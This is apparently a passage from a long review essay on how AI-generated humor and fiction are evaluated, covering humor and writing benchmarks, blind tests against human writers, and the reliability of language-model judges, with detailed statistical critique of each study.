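Every model showed position bias, meaning that a card's place in the list affected whether the model chose it. DeepSeek favored the third card, Grok the tenth and Claude the early ones. Shuffling the cards makes this bias easy to detect, because a card's position then has nothing to do with how funny it is. The bias lowers a model's score, since a card picked for its position is in effect picked at random. People may have the same bias, but the records don't include the order in which players saw the cards.

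Position can't have contributed to the agreement between models, although Fettach and colleagues say that position and topic together explain much of it. They measured agreement by comparing one model's choice in the first ordering with another's choice in the second, so a shared bias toward the third position would make the two models choose different cards.

Topic better explains the models' picks. Jokes about bodies and bodily functions made up 31% to 40% of the picks by every model except GPT-5.2, compared with 21% of players' picks. The same four models also chose sexual jokes more often than players did, while GPT-5.2 chose them less often and favored cards about miscellaneous objects. All five models picked fewer cards about politics or identity than players did, and Fettach and colleagues suspect this is an effect of safety training.

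To test how much these habits explain, the researchers fitted a formula to each model's choices using only the position and topics of the ten cards, without the prompt. On rounds left out of the fitting, the formula predicted Grok's choice 36% of the time, Claude's 24% and GPT-5.2's 17%. Grok repeated its own choice 63% of the time when the cards moved, so a large part of its behavior is stable but depends on something other than position and topics, possibly the joke.

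### Rating how funny a joke is

Choosing the funniest of ten cards doesn't show whether any of them was funny. *JEST*, by Toplyn and Amir, presents a benchmark of 80 short texts with ratings from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). Each text has an everyday remark and a reply. In one that scored 3, the remark is that couples who laugh together tend to stay together, and the reply is "Unless the laughter is because one of them just fell off the roof."

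Seven professional television joke writers rated how funny typical American adults would find each text, so the labels are expert forecasts. No audience heard the jokes, because Toplyn and Amir concluded that measuring live laughter for 80 texts would cost too much. They then kept only the ratings of the three writers who had used the scale most evenly. This raised the share of texts with unanimous ratings from 20% to 41%, partly because three people agree more easily than seven. It also cut the share of texts labeled "not funny" from 41% to 25%.

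In March 2026, Toplyn and Amir tested how closely seven OpenAI models agreed with experts. They used a measure that corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more than small ones. GPT-5.1 scored highest at 0.74, GPT-5.3 scored 0.73, and the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, scored 0.29.

These figures may not show that large models can grade jokes, because a much simpler ability could produce them. ChatGPT wrote the texts meant to be unfunny as ordinary replies, not failed jokes, while a joke-writing program that Toplyn had developed wrote the rest. Given how the experts' ratings were distributed, a program that gave 0 to every text the experts rated 0, and 2 to everything else, would have an agreement of about 0.75. It would match the best model without being able to tell a good joke from a weak one. GPT-5.1 may well do more than this, and reporting its agreement on the jokes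 alone would show whether it does.

### Good writing with the mistakes removed

Readers can prefer one text to another because it has fewer errors, which reveals little about their taste. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that advantage. Twenty models wrote stories, poems, advertisements, comic pieces and other texts, and the researchers screened out texts with serious errors of grammar or fact. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity and style. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, includes a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were similar. It contains 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

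The researchers tested 21 models. Fourteen general language models agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average. Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7%, although such models reach up to 95% on an older benchmark where the worse answer often contains a mistake. On comic writing in English, no general model did better than 58.5%.

One small reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues credit the reasoning, but two other reward models of the same type scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, so the cause of the first model's success isn't clear. Its English score does suggest that the English labels contain a pattern a model can learn. That pattern may not be purely about quality, since the lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected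 ones.

The paper emphasizes how much each model's accuracy varied by genre, but some genres had very few pairs. Almost all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it had only 11 pairs. If so, a reward model that scored 18% there got two of the 11 right.

The results for English scripts are harder to dismiss, even though there seem to have been only 23 pairs. Thirteen of the fourteen general models scored below 50%, and three scored 17%. Random guessing would rarely do so badly. These models seem to share a tendency to choose the scripts that annotators liked less, much as the card-playing models shared a tendency to choose bodily humor.

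### Votes on Reddit stories

Unlike the annotators, who were paid to read every text, Reddit users vote only on what they happen to see, and only if they feel like it. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) draws its data from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a shared prompt. An upvote there may mean a reader admired the story, but stories posted early have more time to collect votes, and longer stories tend to get more of them.

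To deal with these distortions, Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which both stories had at least 10 upvotes and the vote counts differed by at least 25%. The winner was always the story posted later, so a head start couldn't explain its lead. They also removed pairs until the longer story won about half the time. This left 2,480 pairs for testing, all from 2023 or later, and 43,827 older pairs for training.

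The precautions made a clear difference. A model trained without the rule about posting time leveled off at 65% accuracy on the test, despite having about nine times as many training pairs. Another, trained without the length correction, leveled off at 70% and usually chose the longer story. A benchmark with the same flaws as the training data might have given both models higher scores for learning those flaws.

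The best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the Reddit vote 73% of the time. The best reward models trained on the forum's older votes reached 78%, including one with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. As with the captions, training on the audience's past choices helped more than general ability.

Training a reward model to write out its reasoning before judging lowered its accuracy to 72%, whereas Ying and colleagues' best result suggests that reasoning helps. The two benchmarks use different texts, judges and models, so these results don't settle whether reasoning helps models judge style.

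Ying and colleagues object that Reddit votes reflect popularity and timing as well as preference. Fein and colleagues partly address this by keeping only pairs in which the later story won, so the winner had less time to gather votes. But the two stories may still have had different numbers of readers. The later one might have appeared just as the prompt became popular, or its writer might already have had fans. The rule also discards pairs in which the earlier story deserved to win and did.

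Fein and colleagues tested whether what the reward models had learned applied to new writing. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of the trained reward models picked the best and worst of each set. Forty-six people then compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. They chose the higher-ranked story 57% of the time and the lower-ranked one 41% of the time, a small margin for the top and bottom of 64 stories. The reward model had learned from people's stories on Reddit, which may differ from one another in different ways than stories by language models do. The readers were also crowd workers, who may not share the tastes of the forum's users.

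When a judge is trained on pairs, guessing gives the right answer half the time, so rewarding only correct choices also rewards bad reasons for them. Li, Wang and colleagues addressed this in *EnGRICH* (late 2026) by using 12,000 comparisons with written human critiques to teach small models what a sound critique should mention. The models then trained on 48,000 more pairs without critiques, some from LitBench. On all seven benchmarks in the study, they did better than models trained only to make the right choice. The benchmarks included LitBench and two others that cover writing or general preferences.

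*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a reward model to compare new stories that language models write from LitBench prompts. Each pair is compared in both orders to cancel position bias. The resulting win rates show what readers would prefer only if the reward model predicts their taste in AI-written stories. In Fein and colleagues' test on such stories, readers agreed with the reward model only 57% of the time.

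## Blind tests of jokes and stories written by AI

Researchers show people new jokes or stories to see how they react, because records of past votes can't show how an audience will react to something new. In a blind test, people aren't told who or what wrote each piece. Most of these studies are blind, which keeps opinions about AI out of the result as long as people can't tell from the writing who or what wrote it.

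### The MWAHAHA contest

The contest that Tikhonov and Ivanov entered, MWAHAHA ("Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate"), was part of SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language technology. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* that 37 teams entered systems that wrote short jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese, or captions for animated images. Judges saw two outputs for the same assignment and chose the funnier one.

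According to the MWAHAHA results page, anyone on the internet could vote, and the organizers also paid workers from the recruitment site Prolific to vote. In *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission* (2026), the organizer Luis Chiruzzo told the teams, who would have recognized their own jokes, that they could not vote.

The rules were also meant to stop systems from reusing old jokes. SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025) required each joke either to contain two words that rarely appear together or to relate to a given news headline, so that a system couldn't just find a suitable joke on the web. Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting's 2023 study of ChatGPT's repeated jokes, which Tikhonov and Ivanov cite, shows why this was necessary. The 25 stock jokes must have come up an average of about 36 times each. People wrote those jokes and passed them on because they made people laugh, so a vote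 for one would credit the system with someone else's writing.

A new headline has no stock joke, although a system can still fit new names into an old one. Giving both competitors the same headline also keeps either from winning by picking an easier subject. According to *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026), 275 of the 300 assignments in the final test had only a headline, 24 had a headline and two words, and one had only two words, so the results show little about how well the systems handled odd pairs of words.

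### A simple prompt ties for first

The organizers entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts as a baseline, and it tied for first place in every part of the contest. In English, nine systems shared first place with ratings from 1034 to 1081, and the baseline had the highest rating. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system was one of the nine, at 1041, so its first place doesn't show that it was funnier than the baseline.

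Some teams built elaborate systems that only tied with the baseline. Šuppa and colleagues' system, RAGthoven, used humor theories and a collection of 98 existing jokes to plan each joke. It then wrote 12 candidates, criticized them, revised one or two, and picked a winner. In Spanish it was rated 1182 against the baseline's 1140, a lead that predicts winning about 56% of direct votes. It trailed the baseline by 36 points in English and 8 points in Chinese.

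The team also tried versions that let a model choose when to plan, write or revise, for up to 36 rounds. They saw no consistent improvement on 12 English assignments. This is weak evidence, since the sample was tiny and the team judged the jokes itself.

In this contest, the organizers treated two systems as tied if the 95% confidence intervals of their ratings overlapped, so tied systems weren't necessarily equally funny. Requiring no overlap is stricter than testing for a difference at the 5% level. If two independent ratings have equally wide intervals that just touch, chance would produce such a large gap only about 0.6% of the time.

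Tikhonov and Ivanov's English rating had an interval of 1009 to 1064, and the baseline was rated 40 points higher. If the baseline's interval was about as wide, a gap of roughly 39 points would be significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level, so the baseline's plain prompt may really have been slightly funnier. Still, a strict rule makes sense in a contest with 33 English systems, because so many comparisons would produce some differences by luck.

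*Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) reports that in an earlier trial round, one English system was rated 1282 and the baseline 1096, a lead that predicts winning 74% of direct votes. In the final, no English system was rated above the baseline. The trial counted only each participant's highest-rated submission, and the highest of several uncertain ratings is often high partly by luck. Luck alone probably doesn't explain such a large lead, but the scoring rule would have favored participants who submitted many versions.

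All the competitors were programs, so MWAHAHA can't show how AI jokes compare with jokes by people.

### AI captions against popular human ones

In 2024, Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz compared jokes by ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old, with jokes written by people. Raters who didn't know the source found ChatGPT's jokes funnier than those by ordinary people recruited online. Accounts differ on how it compared with professionals. Kim and Chilton (2026) write in *HumorSkills* that the study found ChatGPT was not nearly as funny as professionally published humor. But Gorenz and Schwarz reported that its satirical headlines did about as well as those from *The Onion*.

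Kim and Chilton gave their own system, HumorSkills, a harder test. They used odd pictures from Instagram accounts whose followers write captions in the comments and upvote the best ones. For each picture, they mixed the five most upvoted captions with five by OpenAI's GPT-4o and five by HumorSkills. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Humor Generation* (2025), gives the number of pictures as 20. They recruited 32 raters through university clubs and classes, with an announcement seeking members of Gen Z who like this kind of humor. The raters scored the captions from 1 (not funny) to 5 (very funny) without knowing that AI had written any of them.

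HumorSkills first describes the picture in detail and looks for everyday conflicts that resemble it, such as a breakup or a bad group project. A model trained on 80 popular Instagram captions then writes 30 candidate captions, and another model picks the best five. For a picture of a demolition site, one result was "me mopping up my last relationship".

The HumorSkills captions averaged 2.27, the GPT-4o captions about 0.21 points less and the human captions about 0.08 points more. Kim and Chilton conclude that HumorSkills was as funny as the top Instagram comments because the gap in favor of the human captions was not statistically significant. But if there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would occur only 5.3% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The 95% interval for the human lead runs from about zero to 0.16 points. The data therefore suggest that the human captions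 were slightly funnier.

None of the three sources was very funny on average, since a score of 3 meant "somewhat funny". The highest-rated caption, by HumorSkills, scored 3.62, while the best human caption scored 3.39. The HumorSkills caption described a bearded man whose head had been cropped to a square as "minecraft character looking ahh", which combines a reference to a video game made of blocks with Gen Z slang.

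In two further tests, HumorSkills beat GPT-4o on ordinary snapshots, 2.19 to 1.90, and on museum art, 2.18 to 2.00. Neither test included human captions, so it is unclear whether people would have had a larger lead on pictures that weren't chosen for being strange.

### Who picked the jokes

The result of a comparison depends on how many jokes each side wrote and on who chose the ones the judges saw. If the funniness of a writer's jokes follows a bell curve, the best of 12 jokes will be, on average, 1.6 standard deviations above the writer's usual level, the best of 50 will be 2.2 above, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above. A mediocre writer who shows only the best of 1,000 jokes can therefore look better than a good writer who wrote just one.

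These figures assume that whoever picks the jokes knows exactly what the audience will like. If the picker's scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with the audience's, the gains shrink to about 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 standard deviations, and writing 50 candidates instead of 12 adds just 0.2. This may be one reason the elaborate systems in MWAHAHA barely differed from a plain prompt. Those systems could generate any number of candidates, but a program had to choose among them.

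Instagram followers chose the best human captions, possibly from a very large number, while a model chose HumorSkills' five from 30. This favored the human captions. Tikhonov and Ivanov see the same problem in many studies, which compare unfiltered AI jokes with jokes that comedians or online crowds have already selected. The *New Yorker* captions that beat Claude 3 Opus had a similar advantage.

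The comparison between HumorSkills and GPT-4o, by contrast, was uneven in HumorSkills' favor. Kim and Chilton describe no selection step for GPT-4o, so some of their system's lead may come from discarding 25 of 30 captions rather than from the skills they designed. They acknowledge that a more careful prompt might also have helped GPT-4o.

People can also select the AI's material. In a 2025 study of live improvised comedy that Kim and Chilton mention, audiences only slightly preferred the comedians' own jokes to GPT-4's. But the comedians had chosen which GPT-4 jokes to use and also performed them.

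Sometimes the winner of a blind test depends on whether it compares average ratings or the best jokes. Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* describes an experiment with captions for well-known meme pictures. People working alone made 335 memes, people with a chatbot made 307, and GPT-4o made 150 by itself. A separate group of 98 people, who didn't know the sources, gave GPT-4o's memes the highest average ratings for being funny, creative and worth sharing. But Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Funny?* notes that people made the funniest individual memes in the same study.

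Both results could be true if people's memes varied more in quality, with many bad ones and a few excellent ones. People working alone also made more memes than GPT-4o, so even if the two had been equally good and equally consistent, the funniest of their 485 memes would have had a 69% chance of coming from a person.

The fair comparison depends on what the tester wants to know. To learn what users get when they ask a chatbot for a joke, the tester should use its first answer. To learn whether AI could do a comedy writer's job, the tester should have both sides write many jokes and have the same person choose from both piles without knowing the source. Writers throw away most of what they write, so a test that omits this selection for either side doesn't measure the ability to do the job.

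### Why panels disagree about AI stories

Studies of AI fiction have reached opposite conclusions, in large part because of who judged the texts. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five sets of stories and film synopses, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers. It reports how often readers favored the AI's text for four of the sets.

| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | AI favored |
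|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | A small model trained for the task | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| Literary experts | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| Critics and professional writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The judges in the table who knew more about literature liked AI writing less, but their knowledge may not be the reason, because they also compared it with stronger human writing. The business students compared a small model's writing with that of average writers, while the critics compared early chatbots' writing with published *New Yorker* stories. Business students might have preferred the *New Yorker* stories too.

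Some evidence suggests that the choice of judges matters even when the human writing is excellent. Marco and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which ordinary readers often preferred AI texts to work by canonical authors, including Shakespeare. Casual readers may find four-hundred-year-old English difficult, which would have helped the AI. The *New Yorker* caption experiment avoids that problem because the former cartoon editor and the crowd workers saw the same captions. The editor chose Claude's captions far less often than the crowd workers did, though one editor can't represent all experts.

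To find out what different readers value, Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two texts that person would rate higher, and recorded which features most affected its predictions. A program then sorted the readers into two groups by these features, without using any information about who was an expert.

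Most of the lay readers were in one group and most of the experts in the other, with the literature students divided between them. The models relied more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability for the lay group, and more on variety of topics, sentence rhythm and shifts in mood for the expert group.

This is weaker evidence of different tastes than it appears, because lay readers and experts read different texts. A model of a reader's preferences can only use features that vary among the texts that reader saw. If the *New Yorker* stories differed from the chatbots' stories mainly in mood and topic, the model of anyone who preferred the magazine's stories would rely on those features, whatever that person's background. Giving both groups the same stories would show how much of the difference comes from the readers.

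### Better perception or different taste

One explanation for the gap is that experts notice things other readers miss. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, paid 26 professional writers to read short passages of fiction closely, some from *The New Yorker* and some by language models. The writers marked whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, suited the passage, and was novel. The researchers counted an expression as creative if it passed all three tests.

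Most of the AI passages came from two open models, but a smaller follow-up used five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. For each of these two newer models, the odds that a writer would find an expression creative were about half those for the human authors. The estimates are rough because there were so few passages, and the 95% intervals run from just under a third of the human odds to almost equal. Selection again favored the human authors, since the magazine's editors had accepted their stories for publication.

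The writers could often explain their objections. GPT-5 described someone saying morning blessings in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", and a writer marked the phrase as unsuited to its passage. The phrase is unusual, but the study found that unusual wording is a poor guide to creativity. The researchers checked how rare each expression's wording was in a collection of trillions of words, and the writers judged only about 9% of the rarest quarter to be creative. They did consider "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" creative, although its words are quite ordinary.

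On this view, a lay reader who enjoys an AI story has missed its faults, perhaps because striking phrases make a good first impression. The former *New Yorker* editor's success in predicting the crowd's rankings supports the idea that experts perceive more, because someone whose taste merely differed from the crowd's would have had trouble predicting them.

The other explanation is that experience changes what people enjoy. Someone who has read hundreds of stories with twist endings will expect the next one, while a newer reader will be surprised. Both are reporting their reactions correctly. For some kinds of humor, it isn't obvious who the experts are. A veteran comedy writer might not understand "minecraft character looking ahh", and the students who rated it so highly know far more about that style than most professionals do.

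The professional writers' disagreements also fit this explanation. If they were all perceiving the same qualities in a text, they should have marked the same expressions. Saakyan and colleagues report an agreement of 0.78 on which expressions were novel, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the writers called only 7% of expressions novel, so most of their agreement came from leaving the same ones unmarked. People who marked 7% of expressions at random would score 0.74, so the writers' agreement on particular phrases was only slightly better than chance. Their combined judgments can still reveal a real difference between human and AI passages.

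Saakyan and colleagues also compared the preferences of experts and crowds. They used GPT-5 to count novel and unsuitable expressions in the passages from 450 comparisons by three expert writers and 450 LMArena votes. The experts tended to choose passages with more novel expressions, and unsuitable ones had no measurable effect on their choices. LMArena voters also leaned toward novelty, though the evidence was weaker, and they avoided passages with more unsuitable expressions. Experts may be more tolerant of strange expressions than other readers are.

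There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. GPT-5 was much worse at finding the expressions that writers considered unsuitable than at finding the novel ones, so its count of unsuitable expressions may have measured something else. The experts compared human writing with AI writing, while the crowd compared AI texts with each other. And the two groups' liking for novelty differed so little that chance could explain the difference.

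A more direct test would let lay readers choose between two stories, show them an expert's comments, and ask them to choose again. Readers who switch because they now see a contradiction in the plot missed it the first time, while those who understand the criticism and keep their choice have different taste from the expert. Some people would switch out of politeness, so the test should also show other readers equally confident comments favoring the opposite choice.

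I expect both explanations are partly right. An expert can point out that a joke is old or that a metaphor contradicts the sentence before it, and anyone can check this, but each reader decides whether it spoils the story.

 

### Knowing that the author is a machine

Blind tests hide the author only from readers who can't recognize AI writing. In Saakyan and colleagues' study, a commercial detection program correctly identified every AI passage, so the passages contained clear signs of AI writing. The researchers also cite work showing that people who use AI to write are better than others at spotting it. Some judges may therefore recognize the AI's text, and their opinion of AI may affect their votes. Testers can check for this by asking judges, after they vote, to guess who wrote each text.

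People who ask a chatbot for a joke know that a machine wrote it, which could change how funny they find it. In *Not Human, Funnier*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an AI stand-up comedian that jokes about being a machine. One joke is that it has read every dad joke ever written, which makes it "basically fluent in disappointment". The 32 participants watched this act and another by a GPT model that told ordinary observational jokes as if it were a person. One of those was about going to the store for milk and coming home with 37 other items. Half of the participants saw the GPT model's act first.

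The audience gave the openly mechanical comedian an average of 4.89 for humor and the other act 3.72. They also rated the mechanical comedian as warmer and more humanlike. One participant said it seemed more human "even though it was clearly saying it was an AI".

The statistical evidence for the humor gap is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Huang and colleagues tested 15 qualities but corrected for only the eight results that had already passed the 5% level. This gave a corrected p-value of 0.030 for humor. Correcting for all 15 would raise it to 0.057, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

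The experiment also can't isolate the effect of knowing that the author is a machine, because both acts were AI and they told different jokes. Several participants said that the human-style act used old material and sounded like it was reading from a script, so the machine comedian may have won because its jokes were fresher or its delivery livelier. The study does suggest that a comedian can joke about being a machine, much as a human comedian might joke about a hometown or a family.

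Other evidence suggests that disclosure can hurt. Huang and colleagues cite research in which telling people they were dealing with a chatbot made it less effective, although human touches such as interjections and filler words could make up for this. That research measured how well chatbots did their work, not how funny they were. Huang and colleagues also say that people tend to judge machines by different standards, expecting them to be accurate and objective but also cold. A joke an AI tells about its own coldness can play on this expectation, but one about its childhood might just seem false.

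A tester can measure the effect of an authorship label by showing all raters the same jokes and randomly telling some that a person wrote them and others that an AI did. People should actually have written half the jokes and AI the other half, so that the tester can separate the effect of the label from the quality of the writing. Even a small effect could matter. In the HumorSkills test, a penalty of 0.1 points for captions labeled as AI would more than double the human captions' lead.

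## Using models as judges in place of people

Every blind test needs people to read the jokes, and a developer who changes a system has to recruit them again. A model judge, a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of people, is faster. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), which ranked nine models by their jokes, used one judge to run 25,200 comparisons in about 48 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip. At 15 seconds per comparison, one person would need 105 hours for the same work, and the results would reflect only that person's taste. It is harder to tell whose taste, if anyone's, a model judge's choices reflect.

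### How HumorRank works

The nine contestants each write a joke for 700 prompts, 300 of them from the MWAHAHA contest. The judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, sees two jokes on the same prompt, picks the funnier one or calls a tie, and gives a short reason. One prompt was a headline about countries celebrating World Cup qualification. In one joke, a fan claimed credit for leaving some lucky socks unwashed for six months, and in the other, a soccer player brought a ladder to the celebration. The judge picked the sock joke, and the reason it gave was that the twist was more relatable and less expected. HumorRank swaps the order of the jokes across comparisons to cancel position bias.

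The judge also has to choose labels for the winner's strengths and the loser's faults from fixed lists, with options such as "incongruity", "conciseness" and "weak punchline". The lists draw on the general theory of verbal humor, which describes a joke by six components, including the clash between two meanings, the logic that connects them, the target and the wording. Labels make the judge's choices easier to inspect, but a stale pun can have the same components as a good one.

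Ajayi and Mitra conclude from the labels that the funnier models have mastered mechanisms such as incongruity and conciseness. But the same judge picked the winners and assigned the labels, so the pattern shows what that judge rewards.

Nine models make 36 pairs for each prompt, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. HumorRank can reduce the number of comparisons by running a Swiss tournament, a chess format that pairs competitors with similar records in each round and avoids rematches. Three rounds take 12 comparisons per prompt instead of 36. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the results into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. In a two-round test on the MWAHAHA prompts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second despite winning only 45% of its comparisons. HumorGen-7B, a small model that Ajayi and Mitra had trained to write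 jokes, won 67% but ranked sixth.

This adjustment can go wrong. When every model faced every other on the same prompts, HumorGen came fourth, with a rating 143 points higher. The 95% intervals for its two ratings are far apart, so they must leave out some of the error from comparing only certain pairs. A likely source of that error is the assumption that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a model meets mostly weak opponents, its expected results against strong ones depend heavily on that assumption. Ajayi and Mitra's main leaderboards avoid the problem by using all 36 pairs.

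### The judges that failed

Ajayi and Mitra tried several other kinds of judge first. In one trial, Llama rated each joke on four qualities, and a formula combined the ratings into a score out of 100. The score was exactly 70 for 88.5% of the jokes, and for three in ten headlines, every joke got the same score. An early prompt for comparing jokes in pairs encouraged the judge to reason at length, and the judge called a tie about 62% of the time. The final prompt tells the judge to trust its first impression.

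They also rejected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, because each picked its own joke in 87.5% of the comparisons that included one. For Gemini, this is good evidence of self-preference, since it won only 63% of its comparisons on the MWAHAHA prompts when Llama was the judge. But GPT-5 won 84% with Llama as judge, and with only 40 comparisons per model, chance could easily explain such a small difference.

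### What agreement between two judges can show

Ajayi and Mitra repeated every comparison with a second judge, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. On each set of prompts, the two judges ranked 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order and two in opposite orders. This gives a Kendall's tau of 0.889, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

This is good evidence of reliability, but part of the agreement was easy to get because the models were so unequal. On the MWAHAHA prompts, the top model won 84% of its comparisons and the bottom one won 6.5%, so even a crude judge would probably tell them apart.

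The two judges agreed on 83% of individual pairs of jokes, but a shared bias unrelated to what people find funny could produce that much agreement. If each judge independently chose the longer joke nine times out of ten, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even if readers didn't care about length. Such a bias is plausible because language models are trained on similar text and these two had identical instructions. The five models that played Cards Against Humanity also agreed with one another more often than they matched the player.

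Only a comparison with people can rule this out. Ajayi and Mitra picked 90 pairs in which they considered both jokes funny, and three master's students chose between them without knowing which models had written them. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 should mean chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.416 among the students, between 0.434 and 0.458 for Llama paired with each student, and 0.505 between the two judge models. At face value, Llama agreed with a student about as well as another student did.

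But an alpha of 0 may not mean chance agreement here. Alpha estimates chance agreement from how often each label appears overall, and Ajayi and Mitra describe labeling each vote with the name of the winning model. If nine names appeared equally often, the estimated chance agreement would be about 11%. But each pair contains only two models, so people who chose at random would agree half the time. The alpha for these random choices would be about 0.44 (1 − 0.50/0.89), slightly higher than the students'. It would be somewhat lower if a few models won most of the pairs.

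If the researchers labeled the votes "A" and "B", an alpha of 0.416 would mean the students agreed on about 71% of pairs, a respectable rate for jokes. The actual percentage of pairs they agreed on would show which reading is correct.

Even on the favorable reading, the test was small and its audience unusual, since all three students had studied humor or language technology. Ajayi and Mitra found no significant difference between the students' agreement with each other and their agreement with Llama, but a test with 90 pairs would usually miss a gap of ten percentage points. MWAHAHA offers a better check, because people voted on the contest entries for the same 300 prompts. Running both judges on those entries would show how often they match a much larger audience.

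### A Japanese comedy game

A study of Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players answer an odd prompt with a funny line, found much weaker agreement between models and people. When the prompt was to tear up a coupon and say something, one popular answer was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'"

Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) gathered eight answers to each of 200 prompts for *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*. Three were human answers from Oogiri websites: one with the most votes, one with an average number and one with the fewest. Three were by AI models, one was deliberately serious, and one was a popular answer to a different prompt. Four Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated the same answers.

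The correlation with people's funniness ratings was 0.27 for Claude, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini. Among the most popular human answers, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.06, so the models were almost no help in telling a good answer from a better one.

Sakabe and colleagues don't report how well the human raters agreed with one another, so the noise ceiling can only be estimated roughly. In the HaHackathon competition, agreement on funniness was only 0.124. If two Oogiri raters' scores correlated that weakly, the average of four raters would have a reliability of 4 × 0.124 / (1 + 3 × 0.124), or 0.36, and a perfect predictor would correlate with that average at √0.36, or 0.60. The Oogiri raters probably agreed more than this, because some of the answers were unfunny on purpose. Noise in the human ratings is therefore unlikely to explain why the best model reached only 0.27.

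The models' most obvious mistake was to overrate answers that had nothing to do with the prompt. People gave these answers an average of 0.68 for funniness, while Claude gave them 2.18, GPT-4.1 gave them 2.41, and Gemini gave them 3.29, almost as much as the 3.36 it gave the most popular answers. All three models gave the unrelated answers lower marks for relevance, but this barely affected Gemini's funniness scores.

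The models also overrated answers written by AI. People found these less funny than a human answer with an average number of votes, while Claude and GPT-4.1 rated them above the most popular human answers. Sakabe and colleagues call this self-preference, but GPT-4.1 rated Gemini's answers slightly above its own, so a general bias toward AI writing fits the results better. HumorRank could not detect this bias because AI models wrote all its jokes.

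Sakabe and colleagues also found that funniness correlated most strongly with empathy in people's ratings, but with novelty in the models' ratings. The study defines empathy as how relatable an answer is. The researchers conclude that people and models judge humor by different criteria.

The unusual mix of answers probably contributed to this result. People rated the unrelated answers as both unfunny and hard to relate to, which strengthens the correlation between funniness and relatability in their ratings. The models rated the same answers as novel and fairly funny, which strengthens the correlation between funniness and novelty in theirs. Recalculating the correlations without the unrelated and serious answers would show whether the difference holds for ordinary jokes. Even then, a correlation wouldn't show that people laughed because an answer was relatable, since they may have called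 it relatable because it made them laugh.

Some of the contrast with HumorRank may come from the method. Sakabe and colleagues had models rate one answer at a time, which led Llama to give most jokes a score of 70. Comparing two answers to the same prompt might reveal distinctions that the ratings hid, but a judge that favors irrelevant answers could still pick them as winners. The models in the Oogiri study date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

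### Learning the taste of a particular audience

Tikhonov and Ivanov split the work of judging between a language model and people. The model describes how two jokes differ, and records of human choices determine which differences matter.

To build this system, the researchers had a language model list seven to ten differences between the jokes in each training pair. A program grouped these several thousand differences into 17 features, such as a clear punchline, economy of words and exaggeration. For any new pair, a language model estimates which joke has more of each feature, on a scale from 0 to 1.

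In one example, one joke is about someone who knows all the digits of pi but forgets the order, and it got full marks for natural dialogue. The other, about a friend whose fear of pi is "irrational", got full marks for wordplay. A regression then finds the weights for these features that best reproduce people's choices. Dark humor, for instance, can raise a joke's score for an audience that enjoys it and lower the score for one that dislikes it.

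Tikhonov and Ivanov trained and tested this system on three collections of jokes. The first used votes from Reddit. The second, Humor Mechanics, used raters recruited through the data company Scale AI. The third, Humor Arena, used votes from visitors to a website that compares AI-written one-liners. The table shows how often each version picked the joke that people preferred.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Humor Mechanics | Tested on Humor Arena |
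|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Humor Mechanics | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |
| No training (plain model judge) | 41% | 32% | 37% |

The version trained on each collection did best on that collection. But the version trained on Humor Mechanics matched 72% of the Reddit preferences, a higher share than in its own collection, so the Reddit votes must reflect some preferences that other audiences share. The version trained on Reddit seems to rely mostly on something else that predicts Reddit votes even better but is useless for the other two collections.

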